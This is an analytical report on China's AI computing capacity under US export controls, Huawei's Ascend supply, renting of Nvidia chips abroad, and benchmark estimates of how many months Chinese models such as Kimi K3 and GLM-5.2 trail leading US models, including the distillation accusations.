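Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026. A K3-scale programme would need 16% to 31% of them, which is a large but conceivable share for one lab. A 200,000-chip cluster would need 63%, leaving only about 37% for everyone else, and DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba and Huawei's own cloud all want chips.

The estimate may also be too high for chips that customers have, because Huawei doesn't expect volume supply of the 950DT to begin until the end of 2026 or early 2027. Suppose one lab had 50,000 of them working by the end of March 2027. If it kept them fully busy from then on, it would finish a K3-scale programme between September and the start of December. That leaves very little spare time for a model due by the end of the year.

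Labs can use other Chinese chips for experiments, fine-tuning and inference, and keep their Ascends together for pre-training. They can't easily combine the two in one run, because the chips use different software, networks and number formats. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham cite an estimate that Cambricon shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025, and Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year. If the programme doesn't have to be entirely domestic, labs can also use Nvidia chips for the work outside pre-training.

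### Sparse models lower the bill for everyone

A K3-scale run is feasible on Ascend largely because K3 is sparse, meaning it uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. If K3 used all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token, training it on the same 35 trillion tokens would take 5.9 × 10^26 FLOP, more than was used to train Grok 4. That run would take about two years on 50,000 950DTs.

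A model that used all its parameters for every token would presumably be better, so this isn't a 27-fold saving for the same quality. But sparsity helps at a fixed amount of computing. In Moonshot's tests of designs for K2, raising the total number of experts while holding FLOP constant consistently lowered the model's prediction error, according to *Read on Kimi-K2*. Moonshot chose 384 experts for K2, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, and kept eight of them active. K3 has 896 experts.

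*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, credits the sparser design, new attention mechanisms, and better data and training recipes with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. If that holds at K3's scale, reaching K3's level with K2's methods would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Sparsity doesn't save memory, which Huawei is short of. Adding more experts also stops helping beyond a certain point, which Meituan says LongCat-2.0 had already passed.

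Training compute can be cut by much more than Moonshot reports. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the US startup Magic, describes matching the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, for about $0.5 million on Nvidia chips. Magic puts the compute used at roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, around half of what GPT-3 took to pre-train in 2020. At the table's rate, 1,000 Ascend 950DTs could do that much arithmetic in ten days. A Chinese lab with an equally efficient training method would need far fewer chips to match an already released model.

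But it would be no closer to the best US model of the day if American labs used the same methods, and Chinese methods are especially easy for them to adopt. Moonshot has published K3's design and the code for its attention kernels, expert communication and sandboxes. Epoch AI argues that labs with plenty of computing can copy labs with little as easily as the reverse, particularly when the models are open. A US lab that applied K3's methods to a run the size of Grok 4's would use about 21 times as much computing as Moonshot did for K3.

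## The gap in computing between US and Chinese labs

At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had more than half as much AI computing power as all Chinese companies combined. Chinese labs have come to depend on Nvidia chips that they rent abroad, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could cut off their access to many of those chips.

### How much computing each side has

Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, but Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips and accelerators from other Chinese designers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Most of that comes from domestic chips and rented cloud capacity. Legally purchased and smuggled foreign chips supply smaller but significant amounts.

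ChinaTalk compares this with Epoch AI's figure of 20 million for the whole world. Nvidia is making more than that in 2026 alone, so the comparison must describe roughly the start of the year. The American figures below also come from Epoch AI, which is less certain about Anthropic than about OpenAI. It counts Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as the five largest owners.

| Who | H100-equivalents |
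|---|---|
| Five largest US owners, end of 2025 | about 14 million (71% of the world total) |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, end of 2025 | probably under 4 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | probably over 1 million |
| All Chinese companies, around the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |
| Nvidia cluster that reportedly trained Kimi K3 | 20,000 if H200s, about 45,000 if B200s |
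| DeepSeek's reported Huawei allocation, July 2026 | 8,000 to 13,000 |

The American rows overlap because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.

Only a rough estimate is possible for late 2026. Nvidia's output for the year, 23 million H100-equivalents, would bring the world total to at least 43 million, even without new chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. If OpenAI merely kept its share, it would have about 3.7 million.

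AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's blog post, cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that suppliers shipped 2.008 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, including 678,000 from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei. Other suppliers shipped the remaining 760,000 or so. If those averaged a third of an H100 each and kept arriving at the same rate, they would add about 500,000 H100-equivalents over the year, and Huawei would add at most 880,000. Nvidia's chips would add about 100,000 if they were all H20s and 680,000 if they were all H200s.

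China would then end the year with 4.3 to 4.9 million H100-equivalents, plus any newly rented capacity. That would be about a tenth of the world total and not much more than OpenAI alone would have.

An official Chinese figure partly supports this. Chi and Xu report that the country's "intelligent computing power" reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September, up 146% in a year. If that is FP16 speed, the total equals about 2.6 million H100s and the year's increase about 1.5 million, close to the 1.5 million to 2.1 million that the shipments imply. The official total is lower than ChinaTalk's, presumably because it leaves out machines abroad.

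Blablová and Rahman noted in 2025 that many developers share China's chips and that much of the computing goes into inference. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Huawei's flagship site, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has up to 286 MW of power for AI hardware but only about 7% of the computing of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Colossus 2 had 946 MW in September, so if Huawei uses all 286 MW, it gets less than a quarter as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

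### Spending

America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of US GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba, which plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, with Microsoft, which spent about $80 billion in 2025.

Huawei's 950DT also costs nearly as much as Nvidia's B300 ($37,000 compared with $40,000), but it provides about a quarter as much FP8 arithmetic per dollar.

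The startups have much less to spend than Alibaba. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in its latest round as of the summer. The cards for a cluster of 50,000 950DTs would cost more than half of that, before any spending on servers, networking or staff. Chan attributes Chinese labs' shortage of computing to both export controls and limited capital, so removing the controls would still leave the labs short of capital.

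### What individual labs have to work with

DeepSeek has an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, according to a leaked transcript. This is one of the few figures for a single Chinese lab. Those chips provide less than 1% of the computing OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, though DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips.

Serving users could take up most of those chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the 16,000 chips could realistically process 3.1 trillion to 4.8 trillion tokens a day if they ran only the large V4-Pro model, or 11 trillion to 17 trillion if they ran mostly the smaller V4-Flash. They estimate demand from DeepSeek's API and business customers at 3 trillion to 10 trillion tokens a day, excluding the free chatbot.

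If DeepSeek instead used all 16,000 chips for pre-training, and they were 950DTs, a run the size of Kimi K3's would take about three to five months. The accompanying experiments and post-training would take several times as long. DeepSeek would have to serve its users from other hardware in the meantime.

MiniMax has also been short of computing power, which its founder, Yan Junjie, called the biggest constraint on M4. In response, the team redesigned the system so that only about 0.2% of the data enters the model's calculations, and used solid-state drives directly in the computation. Yan said M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months, but he gave no clear baseline. He also had a reason to blame the hardware, having just given his own model 50 points out of 100. Still, a company with plenty of chips would have had less need for such an extensive redesign.

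Zhipu seems to have access to far more domestic chips. By its own account, it quietly tested GLM-5.3-Flash on a cluster of 100,000 such chips, with no foreign ones, and the model got through 62 trillion tokens (Chen, 2026, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*). The trial was inference, so it doesn't show that Zhipu could use the cluster for one training run. The company also didn't say how powerful the chips were.

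### Nvidia chips already in China

Export controls don't remove chips that Chinese companies already own. Blablová and Rahman estimated that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, mostly versions with reduced performance, while Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Developers used Western hardware to train over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

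Chinese labs still seemed to be working this way in 2026. In *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, Li (2026) reported that domestic chips held more than half of the Chinese market by July, but that Nvidia still dominated frontier training.

Licensed sales looked set to resume in January 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the US government stopped presuming it would deny licences for chips such as the H200 and began reviewing each application. Exporters had to show that American customers had enough supply, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and guard against unauthorised remote use. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that exports could not exceed half of the computing power shipped to US customers. The sales also carried a 25% tariff, according to Introl's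 *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

By November Nvidia was forecasting revenue of $130 billion for its fourth quarter and assuming that none would come from data-centre computing in China, Chen reports. The volume cap can't explain that assumption, since it would still allow large sales, up to half of American shipments. The tariff and the testing made the H200 more expensive and slower to get, while Beijing was urging companies to buy domestic chips. The public evidence doesn't show whether American or Chinese policy discouraged the trade more.

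The forecast is also hard to reconcile with IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in the first half of the year, even though that was 44% fewer than a year earlier. Most of those could have arrived before sales dried up, or come from older stock. IDC's published totals don't include a breakdown by model, so it's hard to tell how useful the chips are for training, since an H20 has only about 15% of an H200's arithmetic speed.

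### Smuggled chips

Smugglers probably brought tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips into China in 2024, according to Blablová and Rahman. That is a small part of China's total stock, but Kimi K3 reportedly needed only about 20,000 chips. If Moonshot bought Blackwell systems, as US officials say, that would be a more recent case of smuggling.

Enforcement has become a political issue in Washington. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records on a Singapore investigation into diverted Nvidia chips, and that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it.

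### Renting abroad

Renting gave Chinese labs a way to use Nvidia's best chips without importing them. Renting became easier in May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips reached Chinese companies outside China in the following year.

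On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department stated that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was located. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the requirement dated from November 2023 and had never lapsed. But the guidance didn't require data centres to stop using chips already installed, and a Chinese lab could still rent from a foreign owner. For example, a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, reportedly housed Nvidia chips that a company called Speedmatrix operated for Alibaba (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

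Labs like renting because it costs far less up front than buying. Renting a B300 cost about $7.19 an hour in late November. At that price, a K3-scale run on 50,000 GB300s, which would take roughly five days, would cost about $43 million. Buying 50,000 Ascend 950DT cards would cost almost $1.9 billion. The owner could reuse the cards, but a startup that needs a large cluster for only a few weeks would much rather rent.

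### Other Chinese chips, and why they don't add up to one cluster

Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba's chip arm T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin accounted for 95% of the accelerators in China that IDC classes as non-GPU, or about 965,000, in the first half of 2026. Subtracting Huawei's chips leaves about 390,000 for the other three. Biren, which makes GPUs, has disclosed that more than 10,000 of its chips are in use.

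A lab can't simply pool these with its Ascends, because every chip in a training run waits for the slowest one at each step. Suppose a lab has 25,000 chips that do 1 PFLOPS each and adds 25,000 that do half as much. If it gives every chip the same amount of work, all 50,000 run at the slower pace, and the cluster delivers 25 EFLOPS, the same as the fast chips alone.

The lab could give the slower chips less work, but it would still face other problems:

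- Each chipmaker has its own fast links and communication software. Data going from one brand to another has to take a slower, more general route.
- The lab needs a separate set of tuned kernels for each brand, and a delay in either set holds up the whole run.
- Chips differ in the number formats they support and in how they round results. When the training error jumps, engineers have more trouble telling a broken chip from a normal difference between brands.

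Data parallelism is the most promising way around this. Each brand's chips would hold complete copies of the model and process their own share of the text, so the two groups would exchange only parameter corrections, once per step. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found limited public evidence of anyone training a single model across several vendors' chips. Existing platforms, such as SenseTime's SenseCore and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink, instead assign separate jobs to different hardware.

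### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new US rule targets chip rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, wrote in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it wanted to keep companies based in countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Chinese customer doesn't apply for the licence. If a data centre takes on such customers only after its chips arrive, its owner or operator may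 need one.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format used. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold, as would about 220 B300s, or three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. If the cluster behind Kimi K3 had 20,000 H200s, its TPP was 26 times the threshold.

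Chips just under the threshold can do 1.5 EFLOPS in FP8. If 40% of that went into useful work, pre-training a model like K3 would take about 15 months.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The licence requirement makes it harder for a local firm in Johor to buy Nvidia chips, whoever its customers are.

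The rule leaves several ways for Chinese companies to keep renting:

- BIS will review applications case by case, so it can still approve some of them.
- Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which is a threat to their next chip orders more than an immediate shutdown.
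- The limit applies to one data centre or to several that are linked to work as a unit. A lab could apparently rent a little under the limit at each of ten unconnected sites. That would be useful for inference and for generating attempts in reinforcement learning, but not for a large pre-training run.
- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt. The same chips can train a language model, so enforcement would depend on knowing what they are actually running.

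Much also depends on proving what a supplier knew. Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over earlier deployments, because it considers some of the rule's claims about their legal status open to challenge. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and could still revise the details. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

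Introl reports that the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to close the rental loophole.

### What losing rented chips would do to Moonshot and Zhipu

Moonshot usually makes a major release every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects to need at least a year for each one if it can no longer use any computing abroad. K3 came out in July 2026. Its successor would be due around January 2027 on the usual schedule, or in July 2027 or later on the longer one.

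This is a conditional forecast from unnamed people, and Moonshot could keep some access through licences or smaller rentals. But the size of the effect is plausible. If computing power alone determined how fast Moonshot works, a doubling of the time its work takes would mean that it expects to lose about half the computing power it uses.

Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, was due in November and is already late. One of the newspaper's sources attributed part of the delay to American labs' increasingly effective defences against distillation, so the delay is poor evidence about chips. The same source said the new restrictions could push the launch from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Zhipu has released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4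 match models three to four times as large.

The rental market may already be reacting. Data centres in Asia are sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. The hourly price of a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, though a single month's change could have other causes.

### Do the controls slow China or help Huawei?

Supporters of the controls can cite Chinese companies' own statements. Yan called computing M4's biggest constraint, and Moonshot expects to release models half as often without foreign chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described the labs as suddenly facing a "dire future" as Washington restricts chips and American labs clamp down on distillation.

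CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build AI computing capacity, so the United States has more reason to put every chip to its most valuable use. Anthropic also argues for keeping the American lead, but it competes with the Chinese labs and would benefit if they had fewer chips.

Others argue that the controls give Huawei customers it would otherwise have to win from Nvidia. Huawei's shipments in China rose 86% in the year to the first half of 2026, while Nvidia's share of the market fell to 34%. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect domestic chips to take almost the whole market. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted by Chen, argues that feedback from these customers improves the chips and software, and that revenue from inference could pay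 for better training chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the controls may increasingly affect how Chinese labs design their models and clusters, more than whether they can build them.

Growth in Huawei's shipments is better evidence than its market share, which would rise even if Huawei sold no more chips, as long as Nvidia sold fewer. But Huawei might have expanded anyway. It already can't meet domestic demand, so having more customers in 2026 raises its prices and profits but does little to increase its output. Over several years, those profits and the experience of more users could make a real difference.

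The two sides are also partly arguing about different controls. Blocking Nvidia's sales protects Huawei from competition, but the restrictions on chipmaking machines and HBM limit how many Ascends it can make. The United States could loosen the controls on Nvidia's sales and keep the restrictions on machines and HBM, which is roughly what it tried with the H200 in January. If Beijing let companies buy the chips, Chinese labs would have more computing straight away and Huawei would have a serious competitor at home.

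Distillation can partly replace computing. Its spread in China could undercut the chip restrictions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). If American labs manage to block it, Chinese labs will need more computing of their own just as the supply they can rent shrinks.

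## How far Chinese models trail the best US models

In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the best released US models on most broad tests. On one popular index, Kimi K3 was only a few weeks behind.

### How to measure a lag in months

The lag at a given score is the date a Chinese model first reached it minus the date a US model first did. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) suits this calculation because it combines many benchmarks into one scale.

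Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March 2025, scored 144.03 in Epoch AI's data. The first Chinese model to reach that score was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released on 25 July with a score of 145.26. That four-month lag equals the shortest Epoch has found since 2023.

That figure is imprecise because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the Qwen model runs from 141.93 to 148.42. At the bottom of that range, the model would only have matched OpenAI's o1, which Epoch dates to December 2024, and the lag would have been seven months.

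The lag also grows every day until the next strong Chinese release, so an estimate made just after one will usually show a smaller lag than an estimate made a few months later. OpenAI's o3 came out on 16 April 2025 and scored 146.76. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 came out later that year and scored between 144.6 and 145.3. None of the three had matched o3 by 1 December, when DeepSeek-V3.2 appeared and o3 was seven and a half months old.

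### The measurements of 2026

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the ECI to compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. The strongest open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January 2026. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and an 8-point gain at that pace would take seven months, so US models were probably improving faster than usual in early 2026.

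Kimi K3 came out after that study. Its preliminary, unofficial ECI score was exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, according to Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found longer lags. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found Zhipu's model as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

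CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the benchmark results. Its V4 study used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI converts ability into a score, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

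Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, shows a much smaller gap. The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) reported that K3 ranked third on the index in July, slightly behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 came out in June, so if it was the first US model to reach K3's score, K3 was at most about six weeks behind. Analysts quoted in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) also described the gap in weeks.

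Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, have tested Chinese models specifically on cybersecurity. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on tests of specific skills and seven months behind on long simulated attacks. It had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading US models. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Chris McGuire interpreted that result as a lag of nearly six months.

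| Measured by | Chinese or open-weight models | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to early 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five domains, some private tests | About 8 months |
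| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Several domains, one private software test | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity only | 4 months on short tasks, 7 on long ones |
| Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Nine benchmarks combined | Probably 6 weeks at most |

Chinese labs have since released stronger models. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and four days later it scored 60 on the Intelligence Index (SemiAnalysis, 2026). Yicai Global's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3* reported that it scored 1,769 on GDPval-AA v2, which tests professional work from 44 occupations, compared with 1,849 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro followed in October, but OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models by late November.

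### Second in the world at front-end coding

In June GLM-5.2 ranked second to Fable 5 in Code Arena's front-end coding ranking, which is based on the web pages people prefer. The South China Morning Post called this a "Global No 2 ranking" in the summary above Shen's report, and linked it to whether China could close the gap with the United States. But the ranking doesn't measure whether a model can do science, find a security flaw or work on a large program with no visible interface.

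CAISI's PortBench measures how well a model can rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. Its score was about the same as the 41% for GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. Both results can be right, because a model that is excellent at building attractive web pages can be mediocre at translating programs.

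Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that the next version was also narrower than the leading US models. OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve very large businesses with many different uses for their models. Zhipu can concentrate on the most valuable uses, which makes post-training easier. Its flagship models have also handled only text. This narrower focus helps Zhipu reach high scores in a few areas with less computing, but it makes those scores a poor guide to how its models perform in other areas.

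### Public tests and private ones

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old when CAISI tested V4 Pro. CAISI's tests put it eight months behind.

One possible reason is that labs can tune models to public benchmarks, or accidentally train on the answers. Critics of K3 called this "benchmaxxing", according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Moonshot itself said K3 had a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Labs also choose which benchmarks to publish, though Moonshot's choices weren't especially flattering. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of its 35 published benchmarks but Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

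CAISI's results are only weak evidence that V4 Pro was tuned to public tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On the private PortBench, the gap was wider, with V4 Pro at 44% and GPT-5.5 at 78%. But the American GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same drop as V4 Pro, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

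CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and outsiders can't check a private test. CAISI did commit to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it used a prompt from Zhipu that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5% to 10%. But in the V4 study it limited how many tokens a model could use on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions on its own. This could penalise a model that succeeds by working for longer.

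### Short questions and long tasks

Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network, a model has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models completed it in six and seven of ten.

If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, K3's result would imply a success rate of about 93% per step, and the US models' results 98% to 99%. A test of single steps would then show a gap of only five or six percentage points. Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's rate precisely. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models reached step 28.5.

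Models that do similarly well on the easier parts of a task can still differ on the hardest part. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Across 41 tasks, K3 reached 32% of the milestones but never the most serious one, which was running its own code on the target. The strongest US models reached that milestone in 20 tasks on average.

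### Stanford's nearly closed gap

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*. The index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). In May 2023 the gap was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

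Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap has also fallen. It was 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the figure was around 3%, the lowest on record, according to the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

A gap of 2.7% is compatible with a lag of several months, because scores bunch together when a test becomes too easy for the best models. V4 Pro averaged 96% and GPT-5.5 averaged 98% across CAISI's three mathematics tests, but they were 34 points apart on PortBench.

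Percentage gaps are even less informative when the scores are ratings based on head-to-head comparisons. K3's lead over Fable 5 in front-end coding was 2.9% of Fable's rating. On the usual Elo scale, that means people would prefer K3's work about 57% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.8%, but people would still prefer K3's work just as often.

The small percentage may be the more useful number for someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions, but it is weak evidence of whether a Chinese lab can match the latest US model on difficult work.

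### Why the lag is only months

Chinese labs stay this close with far less computing power partly because they can copy what has worked elsewhere, including one another's published methods. Zhipu, for example, has open-sourced slime, its reinforcement learning software, and says improvements to the system made that stage of training more than 2.3 times as fast for GLM-5.3.

Developers around the world test Chinese labs' open-weight models and find ways to improve them, as Graylin, an expert interviewed by DW, points out. This gives the labs free help, but rivals can use the same improvements, so it probably does more to keep Chinese labs close to one another than to help them catch up with US labs.

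Efficient design also helps. Besides making their models sparse, Chinese labs store parameters in fewer bits. Chan notes that Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to use 4-bit numbers, which take a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones. Very low precision can make a model worse. US labs are pursuing the same savings, but Chinese labs have put more of their research into efficiency because they need it more.

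### The evidence for distillation

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the labs would have collected about 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.1% of the 35 trillion tokens Meituan used to pre-train LongCat-2.0, so distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training. But the answers would be a very large set of examples for post-training.

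CNAS (2026) argues that distillation also saves Chinese labs computing power, because US companies' chips generate the data. The direct saving is small. Generating 32 billion tokens with a model of 100 billion active parameters takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, under 0.03% of the estimate for K3's pre-training. Distillation saves more by supplying good answers, since a lab without a stronger model to copy may need many failed attempts in reinforcement learning for each success.

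Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output to train Chinese ones, according to Deccan Chronicle. This is the broadest public evidence of the practice. It shows that the practice is common, but not how much it has contributed to any leading model.

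The accusation about K3 is more specific and harder to check. According to Egypt Independent, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3. Fable 5 had been out for about six weeks at most when K3 launched, so Moonshot could have used its answers in late post-training but could hardly have used them for most of K3's pre-training.

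The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did much worse at exploiting security flaws than expected from its other results. Public versions of US models have safeguards against requests for this kind of help, so a lab training on their outputs would collect few good examples. But Moonshot may also just have prioritized other skills.

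Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied the accusations in an interview with Chinese state media. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues instead that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique that Washington has relabelled as theft. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* also notes that the technique is common, but its popularity doesn't address Anthropic's complaint about fake accounts and copying a competitor's product without permission.

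Distillation probably doesn't explain all of K3's success. Mowshowitz thinks that Moonshot would distil even if it helped only a little, and that K3's practical performance may be about what you'd expect from a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

### The crackdown and the nine-month estimate

The US response grew during 2026. In the spring the White House science office issued a memorandum on distillation, both houses of Congress worked on bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a way to coordinate against distillation, according to Fudan University. After K3's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions, CTV News reported.

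The AI companies' own technical defences may matter sooner. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that these defences and the new chip rules are delaying both Zhipu's GLM-5.5 and a flagship model at DeepSeek.

Blocking access hurts the leading Chinese labs most. CNAS points out that after one Chinese developer has absorbed a US model's abilities, others can distil them from that developer's model, so a weaker lab could keep learning from Moonshot's K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Moonshot and Zhipu have no stronger Chinese model to copy, so they would have to discover more for themselves while also losing rented chips.

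In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months versus competitors". Nine months here means the total lag, not an addition to the existing one. That would be up to three months longer than CAISI's six-month figure for GLM-5.2, and still well within the range Epoch has seen since 2023.

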